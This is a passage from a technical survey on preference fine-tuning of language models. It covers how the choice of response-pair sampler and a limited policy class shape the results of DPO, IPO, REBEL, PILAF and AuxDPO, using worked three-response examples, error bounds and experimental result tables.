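Their Remark 4 explains why coverage doesn't prevent it. Earlier work argued that DPO needs a global coverage condition, under which no policy in the class makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference does. A uniform reference over three responses satisfies the condition with $C=3$, because it gives each response probability 1/3 and no policy can give a response probability above 1. The condition bounds the ratio between two policies but doesn't limit how often the dataset compares A with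 C. Even a sampler that draws A 45%, B 10% and C 45% of the time gives a positive $\theta$ under both losses.

IPO reverses the order at the same counts as DPO, because its average labels are the same excesses over one half. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that IPO with an unrestricted policy keeps the right order under every fixed sampler if preferences are strongly transitive. Preferences are strongly transitive if, for any three ranked responses, raters prefer the first to the third at least as strongly as they prefer the first to the second or the second to the third. All Bradley–Terry preferences meet this condition, so the reversal in the three-response case comes from the limited class. For preferences that are transitive but not strongly so, Chen and colleagues find cases where the choice of sampler can put the best response in any position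 except last, even with an unrestricted policy.

### A second weight

Now add a parameter $\eta$ that acts on B alone, so that the proportions are $e^{\theta}:e^{\eta-\theta}:1$. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta,\eta)=w_{AB}(2\theta-\eta+1)^2+w_{AC}(\theta-1)^2+w_{BC}(\eta-\theta-2)^2 .$$

All three terms are zero at $\theta=1$ and $\eta=3$, and these are the only values at which any two of them are zero. Every sampler in the table produces at least two kinds of pair, so every row after the first gives the same policy, the tilted target, with an expected reward of 1.58 and a return of 1.309. This includes the sampler that draws B only 5% of the time. That sampler did harm before because A–C pairs pulled $\theta$ towards 1, which is now the correct value because $\eta$ can raise B separately.

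Reward-based methods also reach the target policy from skewed data in a small simulation. *ShiQ* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning language models with rewards, uses three arms with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, a uniform reference, and 10,000 pairs. The arms are drawn from two distributions, which pick the worst arm 70% and 90% of the time. ShiQ and another reward-based method converge to the exact target. DPO converges to a different policy, which *ShiQ* attributes to the labels not following the Bradley–Terry model.

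IPO's target depends on the sampler, so the policies still differ slightly with two weights. With Bradley–Terry preferences and $\beta=0.1$, B gets 87% on reference-sampled pairs and 86% on pairs from the skewed sampler.

The one-weight case can also show how the effect grows with the misfit. Replace B's reward with a variable $b$. The one-weight class contains the target when $b=-1$, and for any $b$ the solution is

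$$\theta=1-(1+b)\,\frac{2w_{AB}+w_{BC}}{4w_{AB}+w_{BC}+w_{AC}} .$$

The pair counts affect the result only through the fraction, and the factor $1+b$ measures how far the reward is from one that the class can represent. At $b=2$, reference-sampled pairs give −0.50 and the skewed sampler gives 0.38. At $b=-0.9$, they give 0.95 and 0.98, so changing the sampler has almost no effect.

The three-response case proves that a reversal is possible with perfect labels and perfect optimization, and it identifies the cause. A language model has counterparts to both the misfit and the pair counts, but this case doesn't show how large they are, how often reversals happen in real models, or how much reward those models lose. In a talk on the work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) said that in general there is no way to predict whether the preference data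 will lead to a good or a bad outcome. With three responses, the outcome is predictable because the rewards and features are known. Reversals severe enough to make a model worse overall do not seem to be the usual result. In Gopalan and colleagues' main comparison of fine-tuned language models, DPO had higher accuracy on held-out preferences than the starting model in 11 of 12 settings, although this accuracy is only a rough proxy for expected reward.

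### Pairs that match the reference

The skewed sampler lowers the reward because its pairs don't match the policy that training starts from. If the reference has the same distribution as the sampler, with A at 47.5%, B at 5% and C at 47.5%, the fit still gives $\theta=0.38$, because the formula for $\theta$ doesn't involve the reference. But training then raises the expected reward, from 0.575 to 0.634.

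B still becomes rarer, falling from 5% to 2.8%. When the reference rarely produces B, moving probability from C to A raises the return more than making B common does. The policy with the highest return in this class has $\theta\approx0.68$ and produces B less than 2.8% of the time. A fall in the probability of the best response therefore does not by itself show that the sampler has done harm.

For the squared loss, the rise in reward is a general result when $\beta$ is large. If the pairs come from the reference, the earlier formula for the first-order change in expected reward in a log-linear class reduces to

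$$\frac1\beta\,c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c\;\ge\;0 ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features under the reference and $c$ is their covariance with the reward. A covariance matrix cannot produce a negative value in this expression. With several prompts, averages over prompts replace $\Sigma$ and $c$, and the result holds for the average reward, though the reward on a single prompt may fall. The KL penalty uses up half of the gain.

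With a uniform reference and rewards of 1, 2 and 0, $c=-1/3$ and $\Sigma=2/3$, so the predicted gain is $1/(6\beta)$. At $\beta=10$ this is 0.0167, and the exact gain is 0.0171. The skewed sampler instead lowers the reward by about $0.126/\beta$, so raising $\beta$ makes the drop smaller but doesn't turn it into a gain.

The guarantee can fail when $\beta$ is small. Keep the same class and the uniform reference, but let the rewards of A, B and C be 1, 0 and 5. Reference-sampled pairs give $\theta=0.5/\beta$. The fit favours A because A is slightly better than B, but C, which is much better than both, loses probability as $\theta$ grows. Training changes the expected reward from 2 to 2.04 at $\beta=1$, 1.89 at $\beta=0.5$ and 1.03 at $\beta=0.1$.

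It can also fail for DPO, however large $\beta$ is. Take three responses with features 0, 1 and 3, rewards of 0, 10 and 1, and a uniform reference from which both responses in each pair are drawn independently. The features and rewards have a negative covariance, so the squared loss gives a negative $\theta$. At $\beta=10$ this raises the expected reward from 3.667 to 3.684. DPO uses preference probabilities, which are nearly the same for reward gaps of 5 and 10. It gives a positive $\theta$ and lowers the expected reward to 3.664. The drop is small, but it shows that some loss functions can lower the expected reward even when the pairs match the reference.

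The guarantee also allows a gain of zero. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives such a case for DPO. A and B share a reward $r>0$, C has a reward of 0, and C's features lie halfway between those of A and B, so the class is again $e^\theta:e^{-\theta}:1$. With reference-sampled pairs, the effects of the pairs that favour A and those that favour B cancel, so both DPO and the squared loss leave the policy uniform for every $r$ and $\beta$. But a policy can reduce C's probability by favouring either A or B, although this increases the KL penalty. Near $\theta=0$, the gain in reward exceeds the added penalty when $\beta<r/3$. At $r=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the uniform policy has a return of 0.667, and the best policies in the class reach about 0.890.

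Gopalan and colleagues call this example degenerate because its reward is symmetric, and point out that their own example makes the policy strictly worse. But the symmetry exposes a weakness of on-policy training. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can end at the same inferior policy even when its pairs come from an online sampler built from the current policy and the reference. In the tied case, those two policies are identical at the start of training, so the online sampler draws the same uniform pairs and the gradient is zero. On-policy squared loss also has a zero gradient there, but when $\beta<r/3$ the starting point is a local minimum of the return. Any imbalance between A and B in the first few batches would therefore grow and move training to one of the two better policies.

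## Error bounds and convergence rates

We can compute the fitted policy for every sampler when there are three responses, but this is impossible for a language model. Theorists instead prove bounds that hold for every reward and policy class that meets certain conditions. A bound on the final reward usually combines the approximation error with the effects of finite data and incomplete training, and the sampler affects each of these differently.

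### The bound for REBEL

Gao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for REBEL. They assume (Assumption 1) that in each round $t$, the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ has a pairwise squared loss of at most $\epsilon$. This loss uses the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference and $\beta=1/\eta$, and each pair has one response from $\pi_t$ and one from the base distribution $\mu$.

The average is over the whole distribution of pairs, not only those in the training batch, so $\epsilon$ includes every source of error in the fit.

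The second ingredient is coverage. Choose any comparison policy $\pi$ and let

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} .$$

Theorem 1 bounds how far the best of the learned policies can fall below the comparison policy in expected reward, with no KL penalty subtracted. After $T$ rounds with a suitable learning rate, the gap is at most on the order of $\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\epsilon}$.

The proof treats each round as an exact update on a slightly wrong reward. Let $\Delta$ be $\frac1\eta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)-r$, which is the round's residual up to a constant. Then $\pi_{t+1}$ is proportional to $\pi_t\exp(\eta(r+\Delta))$. The first term of the bound is the error from stopping after $T$ exact updates, and the second is the error from using $r+\Delta$ instead of $r$. The fit limits the squared error under $\mu$, but the comparison uses the squared error under $\pi$, which can be up to $C$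 times as large.

The appendix gives the second term as $\sqrt{10\,C\epsilon}$, but the factor of 10 is unnecessary. The loss on these cross-source pairs is $V_1+V_2+D^2$. The proof needs only the mean squared distance, under $\mu$, between $\Delta$ and its average under $\pi_t$. That distance is $V_2+D^2$, which is at most $\epsilon$, so $\sqrt{C\epsilon}$ is enough.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon=0.01$. If $C=4$, the second term is 0.2. If $C=400$, it is 2, so the bound guarantees nothing, because no policy's expected reward can be more than 1 below another's. With $C=400$, $\epsilon$ would have to be 0.0001 to bring the term back to 0.2.

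The first term can be just as weak. With a uniform starting policy, it is $2A\sqrt{\log|\mathcal Y|/T}$, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible responses and $A$ bounds how far the fitted rewards can lie from their average under $\pi_t$. For $10^{470}$ responses and $A=1$, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 433,000 rounds. For other starting policies, the same proof works with the KL divergence from the comparison policy to the starting policy in place of $\log|\mathcal Y|$. If that divergence is 10, 4,000 rounds are enough.

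### Why one response is on-policy

The difference in reward between the comparison policy and $\pi_t$ depends on the errors at both policies' responses. The base distribution has to cover the comparison policy, and the on-policy response covers $\pi_t$.

If both responses came from $\mu$, the bound would need a second coefficient, the largest value of $\pi_t/\mu$. This coefficient could be very large. For example, if $\mu$ is uniform and $\pi_t$ puts all its probability on one response, it equals the number of possible responses. In Remark 2, Gao and colleagues give this as the reason for the default pair.

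According to the remark, another sampler can also replace the on-policy one if it covers $\pi_t$, such as one that takes the worst of several draws from $\pi_t$. This sampler covers $\pi_t$ but can give some responses very little probability. If the highest-scoring response has a probability of 1%, it is the worst of five draws only when all five draws produce it, which has a probability of $10^{-10}$. The extra coefficient is then at least $10^8$. The bound therefore gives almost no support to the paper's experiments with best-versus-worst pairs.

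Coverage coefficients are often large for language models because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If the comparison policy makes each token of a 500-token response 5% more likely than the base distribution does, the product is about $4\times10^{10}$. The KL-regularized target is easier to cover. When the base distribution is the reference policy, $C$ is at most $e^{R/\beta}$ for responses of any length, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. For $R=1$, this bound is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

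### The fitting error changes with the sampler

In Theorem 1, both $C$ and $\epsilon$ depend on the base distribution, and in a limited policy class $\epsilon$ may change by more than $C$ does. The base distribution with the smallest $C$ therefore may not give the smallest error bound.

Take three responses A, B and C with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The current policy produces them 10%, 1% and 89% of the time, and the class can multiply those probabilities only in the proportions $e^\theta:e^{-\theta}:1$. The comparison policy always answers A. With $\eta=1$, unlimited data and perfect optimization, one round gives:

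| Base distribution over A, B, C | Coverage coefficient | $\epsilon$ | $\sqrt{C\epsilon}$ | A's probability after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 2 | 0.890 | 1.33 | 10% |
| 25%, 0%, 75% | 4 | 0.038 | 0.39 | 22% |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 0.038 | 0.20 | 23% |

The first distribution covers the comparison policy twice as well as the second, but its bound is more than three times as large. The first distribution draws B half the time, and the policy class cannot raise both A and B relative to C, so the best fit leaves the policy unchanged. The second distribution never draws B, and its fit gets B wrong, but B is rare and the comparison policy never uses it.

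The last row is the best possible for this comparison policy. The base distribution gives every response at least $1/C$ times the probability that the comparison policy gives it, so at any setting of the weights the loss is at least $1/C$ times what it would be with $\mu=\pi$, and the product $C\epsilon$ can't fall below its value at $\mu=\pi$. Choosing $\mu=\pi$ is of little practical use, because a developer who could already sample from a much better policy would have little need to train one.

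According to Gao and colleagues, if the policy class is log-linear and the reward is linear in the features, $\epsilon$ is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of pairs. If the reward isn't linear, $\epsilon$ stops shrinking at the approximation error.

### How far a density ratio can amplify the error

For least squares in general, a tighter proof cannot remove the factor of $C$ from the bound. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies a regression that is trained on inputs from one distribution and evaluated on inputs from another. The true function is the same for both, and no input is more than $C$ times as likely in the second distribution as in the first. The class contains a function that is within $\epsilon_\infty$ of the truth at every input.

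With unlimited data, the squared error of least squares on the new inputs is at most of order $C\epsilon_\infty^2$. Their Proposition 2.2 constructs cases, with only two functions in the class, where the squared error comes arbitrarily close to $C\epsilon_\infty^2$, so the unsquared error comes arbitrarily close to $\sqrt C\,\epsilon_\infty$.

For example, suppose the true function is zero everywhere, $\epsilon_\infty=0.1$ and $C=25$. One function is wrong by 0.1 at every input, so its mean squared error is 0.01 under any distribution. The other is correct except on a region containing 4% of the training inputs, where it is wrong by 0.499. Its training error is $0.04\times0.499^2\approx0.00996$, so least squares selects it. If all the new inputs fall in that region, its mean squared error is 0.249, almost 25 times the first function's.

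Their alternative, disagreement-based regression (DBR), compares each pair of functions only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$. For each candidate, it finds the largest amount by which the candidate's loss exceeds another function's on those inputs, then chooses the candidate for which this amount is smallest. In the example, with $\tau=0.3$, the two functions differ by at least $\tau$ only in the 4% region. The second function can no longer offset its large errors there with slightly smaller errors elsewhere, so DBR chooses the first.

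DBR limits the squared error on the new inputs to

$$17\,\epsilon_\infty^2+O\!\left(C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of functions in the class, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The density ratio no longer multiplies the approximation error, but it still multiplies the statistical error. Unlike Shimodaira's reweighting, DBR doesn't need to know the new distribution.

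The method has two serious limits. Amortila and colleagues say it does not appear to be computationally tractable. It also requires the class to contain a function that is close to the truth everywhere. If the class contains only a function that is close on average over the training inputs, no method that returns a member of the class can avoid the amplification.

In preference fitting, the sampler supplies the training inputs, and the comparison policy's responses are the new inputs. Suppose some policy in the class has a residual within $\epsilon_\infty$ of a constant at every response to a prompt. Two residuals then differ by at most $2\epsilon_\infty$, so with unlimited data and perfect optimization, REBEL's $\epsilon$ is at most $4\epsilon_\infty^2$ for every sampler. This gives a second term of $2\epsilon_\infty\sqrt C$, and here a smaller $C$ does lower the bound. But the condition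 is hard to meet for log-probability ratios, because it includes strings that no sampler would produce, where a policy can be wrong by a very large factor.

### Statistical error

A finite dataset causes error even when the class contains the target, and pairing affects that error too. Lee and colleagues compare two ways of training a reward model on scored responses with a squared loss. Pointwise regression fits the scores, and difference regression fits the differences between scores at the same prompt. The data contain $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ responses each, all drawn independently from one policy. The true reward is $f(x,y)+b(x)$, where the class contains $f$ and $b$ can be any function of the prompt.

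That term can badly distort pointwise regression. Suppose reward rises by 1 for every extra 100 words at each of two prompts. At the first, answers of 100 and 200 words score 4 and 5. The second prompt is harder, and answers of 400 and 500 words score 1 and 2. Pointwise regression on all four scores gives a slope of −0.8, while the difference within each prompt gives the correct slope of 1.

Differencing removes only error that is constant across the responses to a prompt, such as $b$. The tilted target does not depend on $b$, so $b$ does not make a preference fit misspecified in the relevant sense. If part of the reward varies between responses and lies outside the class, differencing does not remove it, and the fit is again a weighted projection.

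For a finite class of reward models, Lee and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the predicted score, after subtracting its average at each prompt. Leaving out constants and a factor of $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ on the terms that depend on sample size, the bounds are

$$\text{pointwise: }\ \epsilon_{\rm aprx}+\frac{F^2+FR_{\max}}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \text{difference: }\ \frac{F^2}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2+FR_{\max}}{N}.$$

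Here $N=N_xN_a$, $F$ and $R_{\max}$ are the largest magnitudes of a prediction and a score, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $\epsilon_{\rm aprx}$ is the squared error of the best pointwise fit. With 1,000 prompts, eight responses each, $F=1$ and $R_{\max}=10$, the $FR_{\max}$ term contributes 0.01 to the first bound and 0.00125 to the second. The $F^2/N_x$ term is 0.001 in both, since sampling more responses to the same prompts gives no information about new prompts.

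Differencing isn't always better than pointwise regression. In the two-prompt example, the lengths vary much more between prompts than within them, so with equal noise the pointwise slope has a tenth of the variance of the difference-based slope. If $b$ were zero, pointwise regression would be more accurate. For linear classes, Lee and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better, because their relative performance depends on how much the features vary between responses to the same prompt.

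For DPO's logistic loss, the information in a pair also depends on the reward gap. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, assume Bradley–Terry labels and a reward that the class can represent exactly. With equal weight on every prompt, the information matrix of a sampler is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,gg^\top\big],$$

where $p$ is the preference probability and $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards. The inverse of this matrix, divided by the number of pairs, approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The best pairs are therefore close in reward, so that the rater's choice is uncertain, but different in their gradients.

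Under the pairwise squared loss, a pair with a large reward gap is as informative as a tie with the same $g$ if the scoring noise has the same variance for every response. If scores are exact and the class contains the target, the statistical error is zero once the pairs determine the weights.

### Pairs that undo the logistic curve

With on-policy pairs, the gradient of the squared loss aligns with that of the KL-regularized return. DPO's gradient does not, because it uses the error in preference probability, $\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta g)$, instead of the error in the reward gap, $\Delta r-\Delta g$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap and $\Delta g$ is the implicit reward gap. When the two gaps are close, the probability error is roughly $\sigma'(\Delta g)$ times the reward error, and this factor is small when one response is clearly better than the other.

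Feng and colleagues correct for it by changing the sampler. Their theoretical version, T-PILAF, sometimes draws both responses from the current policy. At other times it draws one from a policy proportional to $\pi_\theta e^{g_\theta}$ and the other from one proportional to $\pi_\theta e^{-g_\theta}$. With the prescribed mixing probability and prompt weights, the weight on a pair is proportional to

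$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')\,\big(2+e^{\Delta g}+e^{-\Delta g}\big)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')}{\sigma'(\Delta g)} .$$

The derivative cancels, leaving the gradient of the squared loss on ordinary on-policy pairs. By Theorem 4.1, this gradient points in the direction of the return's gradient, up to a second-order error. If the implicit gap is 0 and the true gap is 1, the linear approximation of the error in preference probability is 0.250, while the actual error is 0.231. If the true gap is 3, the values are 0.75 and 0.45. In a limited policy class, such errors may remain at the best policy, so the match with the return may not become exact.

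If the class contains the target, T-PILAF also has a statistical advantage. Its information matrix at the optimum is proportional to the curvature of the return, so the estimate is most precise in the directions where an error would reduce the return most.

The practical version uses each kind of pair half the time, which is exactly right only if the implicit reward is the same for every response. If the implicit reward is normally distributed under the current policy with a standard deviation of 1, 73% of pairs should come from the two tilted policies.

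Feng and colleagues tested this version by training Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model in place of human raters and $\beta=0.1$. In the second round of DPO, the model reached a reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25.0, compared with −10.16 at 35.2 when trained on ordinary on-policy pairs. This result supports using the sampler with DPO, but the theory predicts no such advantage for the squared loss.

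### Training speed

The same correction can speed up optimization. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) analyzes DPO's logistic loss with Bradley–Terry preferences and rewards between 0 and 1. Every response has its own logit, so the policy class contains the target. Training starts at the reference policy and uses exact gradients, as if the data were unlimited.

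The error bounds apply to the fitted reward gap for each pair of responses. With uniform sampling, the error is at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ steps, so it is below 0.001 after 14 steps. This is linear convergence, in which each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error. An example with three responses, whose rewards are 0, 1/3 and 1, proves that uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly in general.

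Their mixed samplers converge quadratically, meaning that each step roughly squares the error once it is small. They combine uniformly sampled pairs with pairs in which one response is sampled in proportion to $e^r$ and the other in proportion to $e^{-r}$. When the reward $r$ is unknown, the current implicit reward replaces it. The pair weights are again proportional to $2+e^{\Delta g}+e^{-\Delta g}$, but they apply to a uniform distribution instead of the current policy. The weights cancel $\sigma'$, and the chosen learning rate then removes all first-order error in one step.

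Take two responses with a reward gap of 1, an even reference and $\beta=1$. The error in the fitted gap is:

| Step | Logistic loss, uniform pairs | Logistic loss, mixed sampler | Squared loss, uniform pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0013 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0032 | 0.0000004 | 0 |

The mixed sampler uses the implicit reward, and the learning rate for the squared loss is ½. With one logit per response, the squared loss on uniform pairs has the same curvature in every direction that changes the policy, so one step of the right size reaches the target for any number of responses. Shi and colleagues prove a separation between uniform and mixed sampling that is therefore specific to the logistic loss. With noisy gradients, their mixed samplers converge linearly to an error level that the noise determines.

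Uneven sampling slows convergence under the squared loss. Suppose the sampler draws responses A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time. With a learning rate that corrects the gap between A and B in one step, each step removes only 3% of the remaining error in C relative to A and B, so reducing that error by a factor of 1,000 takes 227 steps.

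## Language-model experiments

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) changed the source of the response pairs but always trained with DPO. DPO uses a logistic loss, so the results apply to the squared loss only by analogy. Earlier comparisons had disagreed about whether a model learns more from its own responses than from other models' responses. Li and Khashabi point out that some of those comparisons changed the algorithm along with the data.

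### Changing the source under DPO

The experiments start from two models with 8 billion parameters each. Tülu 3 SFT had been trained only on demonstrations, while Llama 3.1 Instruct had already received preference training from Meta. One source of response pairs is an existing dataset, either HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts with responses from a pool of models. The other source is the starting model, which generates several responses to each prompt. A reward model scores these responses, and the best and worst form a pair.

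The second source consists of best-versus-worst pairs from the starting model, which is the reference policy and stays fixed. Li and Khashabi call these pairs on-policy, but they don't meet the definition used here. Even before selection, the responses don't follow the reference's own distribution, because a temperature of 0.7 makes likely tokens more likely and a top-p of 0.9 discards the least likely tokens at each step.

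The main measure is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below are percentages, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| DPO, existing pairs | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
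| DPO, pairs from the reference | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 17.75 | 27.79 | 27.11 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| SIMPLEMIX | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

Replacing the existing pairs with the reference's own changes the win rate by less than one point in every column. With 805 prompts, a plain win rate near 28% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. This is only a rough guide because all the models answer the same prompts, but it is enough to make the differences unconvincing.

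The differences are larger on individual tasks than in the overall score. For Llama trained on UltraFeedback prompts, the reference's own pairs raise the win rate by 5.72 points on mathematics and 7.02 on coding relative to the existing pairs, and lower it by 2.85 on creative writing and 3.29 on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi had expected the source of the pairs to make little difference on open-ended tasks, partly because a 2024 comparison of online and offline training by Tang and others (a different paper from AGRO) found the smallest gap on general user queries. They found that longer answers did not explain the pattern.

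A limited policy class could produce this pattern. If the model cannot fit every task at once, training on each source of pairs will favour the tasks that those pairs weight most heavily. The pattern could also arise because the reward model is less reliable on creative writing, or because the other models' stories contain something that the starting model never writes. The win rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

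SIMPLEMIX trains on equal shares of both sources and has the highest win rate in every column. The abstract reports an average advantage of 6.03 points over the two single-source runs, but this matches only the Tülu results. The average is 3.0 points for Llama and 4.5 over both models. Every method trains on the same number of pairs, so the gain doesn't come from more data.

The earlier formulas don't easily explain this result. SIMPLEMIX takes the union of two datasets of pairs. If the pairs stay intact, this is the separate design, which was the weakest in the five-response case. But a language model shares its weights across prompts, so comparisons on other prompts may supply the information this design lacks. A mixture also cannot improve on a fully converged single-source fit on that source's own loss, but it can still have a higher win rate because the test prompts combine tasks on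 which different sources do well.

Li and Khashabi suggest that other models' responses help by making the data more diverse, since a model's own responses to a prompt often begin with the same words. A shared opening would matter because a response's log-probability ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-probability ratios. If two responses share their first 50 tokens, those 50 terms cancel when one response's ratio is subtracted from the other's, so the pair gives no direct information about how the response should begin.

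DPO-Mix-P is these experiments' version of the mixed sampler that Shi, Zhou and Du proposed to speed up DPO. It draws responses from two altered copies of the current policy, one that increases the changes made so far by half and another that halves them. If training has made a response four times as likely as under the reference, the two copies make it eight times and twice as likely, before normalization. The sampler follows the policy as it changes and beats the fixed pairs from the reference by 0.5 to 2.5 points. This is the closest thing in the table to evidence that fresh samples help, but the altered copies also change the weighting, so freshness may not be the cause. HyPO keeps the existing pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses, which changes the loss as well as the source of responses.

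### Experiments with a squared loss

Sun and colleagues use the same large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, to label the training pairs and to evaluate the trained policy. This removes one difficulty with win rates, because a bad score cannot come from a disagreement between the training reward and the test.

The starting policies are Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 demonstrations. Each starting policy answers 120,000 prompts several times. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response becomes the winner of a pair, and a random one becomes the loser. Unlike best-versus-worst pairs, these pairs often compare a good response with another good one, which matters when the policy class is limited. The evaluation uses 1,024 prompts from the same source as the training prompts and 805 from AlpacaEval.

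In a first experiment, Sun and colleagues changed the prompts instead of the responses. The same 8-billion-parameter model produced pairs for real user prompts and for synthetic ones. Training on the real prompts led to higher rewards on held-out real prompts than training on the synthetic ones. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, results varied too much among three runs to show a difference. The higher reward is consistent with prompts acting as weights in a misspecified fit, but an ordinary failure to generalize from synthetic to real prompts would produce the same result.

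The framework also has online versions, in which the current policy generates new responses at every training step. With a squared distance, the online version is the policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO). Comparing RLOO with an offline squared fit therefore compares samplers under the same loss, provided that the reward, the reference and $\beta$ are the same. Published results may contain such comparisons without describing them this way.

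Sun and colleagues say that an online version with a KL distance outperforms existing algorithms. If that advantage holds generally, the result that on-policy squared loss follows the gradient of the return would not explain it. The two distances also produce updates of different sizes. For two responses at the start of training, raising the reward gap from 1 to 10 makes the squared-loss gradient 10 times as large but the KL gradient only about 2.2 times as large. A policy trained with the KL distance may do better because a few extreme rewards cannot dominate an update.

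REBEL also uses a squared loss. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with it and reported a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 30.1%. That score alone does not show how the sampler affected the result. Testing that would require a second run with the same loss, reward and learning rate but a different base distribution.

Gao and colleagues report that REBEL outperforms DPO on a summarization task when fine-tuning a model with 6.9 billion parameters. But REBEL collects new responses in each round, while DPO learns from a fixed dataset. The two methods also use different losses and labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sampler.

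### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues address misspecification by changing the loss rather than the pairs. Their method, AuxDPO, adds the per-response free variables described earlier to DPO's logistic loss.

The first-order optimum of the KL-regularized return depends on the reward only through $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[r\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}]$. Adding a function $\delta$ to the reward therefore leaves that optimum unchanged if

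$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\big]=0 .$$

The functions that satisfy this equation form the null space of a matrix built from the policy's gradients, and AuxDPO allows any $\delta$ in that space when minimizing the loss.

In the three-response class with a uniform reference, the initial scores of A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint is $\delta_A=\delta_B$. With $\beta=1$, the rewards 1, 2 and 0 equal $\theta$ times those scores plus $\delta$ when $\theta=-0.5$ and $\delta=(1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$. Because this fit is exact, it doesn't depend on the number of comparisons of each kind. With 5 comparisons of A–B, 5 of B–C and 50 of A–C, DPO gives $\theta=0.40$ and lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.895, while AuxDPO gives $\theta=-0.5$ and raises it to 1.20. AuxDPO therefore removes the dependence on the counts, but it doesn't reach the best policy in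 the class, which has $\theta=-0.995$. AuxDPO's $\theta$ is close to the best policy's only when $\beta$ is large.

The practical loss for $n$ training pairs is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(g_\theta(y_w^i)-g_\theta(y_l^i)+\delta_w^i-\delta_l^i\big)+\lambda\,\Big\|\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\delta_w^i\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_w^i)+\delta_l^i\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_l^i)\big)\Big\|^2 ,$$

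where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winner and loser of a pair. The second term replaces the exact constraint with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, and it averages over the training responses instead of the reference's.

That substitution can make the method fail. Under the counts above, A appears 55 times in the data, B 10 times and C 55 times, so the estimated constraint becomes $55\,\delta_A=10\,\delta_B$. For every value of $\theta$, some $\delta$ now satisfies this constraint and fits the rewards exactly, so the data no longer determine the policy and the result depends on where the optimizer starts. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, so there is no reason to expect the estimated constraint to be correct there either.

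Theory and practice also differ in the number of responses. The theory counts every possible response, which gives far more responses than weights and therefore a large null space. A training set has far fewer responses than the model has weights. If each of RewardBench V2's 1,870 prompts gives one pair and 80% of them go to training, there are 2,992 auxiliary variables and, for the largest model, about 8 billion equations. Unless the gradient vectors are linearly dependent, only $\delta=0$ satisfies all the equations, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. The implementation includes a further term to keep $\delta$ from vanishing. The null-space argument therefore cannot fully explain why AuxDPO works on language models, although the method does work, at least by the measures below.

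### AuxDPO's results

Gopalan and colleagues compare AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP, which adds to DPO a penalty for lowering the probability of the preferred response. They train all the weights of three models. They test on RewardBench V2, a set of preference comparisons, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions that they turn into comparisons by pairing the correct answer with a wrong one. A model is correct on a pair if it favours the preferred response. "Same data" below means training on 80% of the test's own dataset and evaluating on the rest, and "transfer" means training on UltraFeedback.

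The figures, from the October 2025 version of the paper, are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the starting model.

| Model and test | DPO, same data | AuxDPO, same data | DPO, transfer | AuxDPO, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.14 | 63.26 | 8.16 | 14.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench V2 | 56.01 | 66.72 | 14.31 | 32.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.58 | 45.83 | 6.25 | 12.52 |
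| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench V2 | 77.21 | 86.37 | 14.11 | 43.27 |
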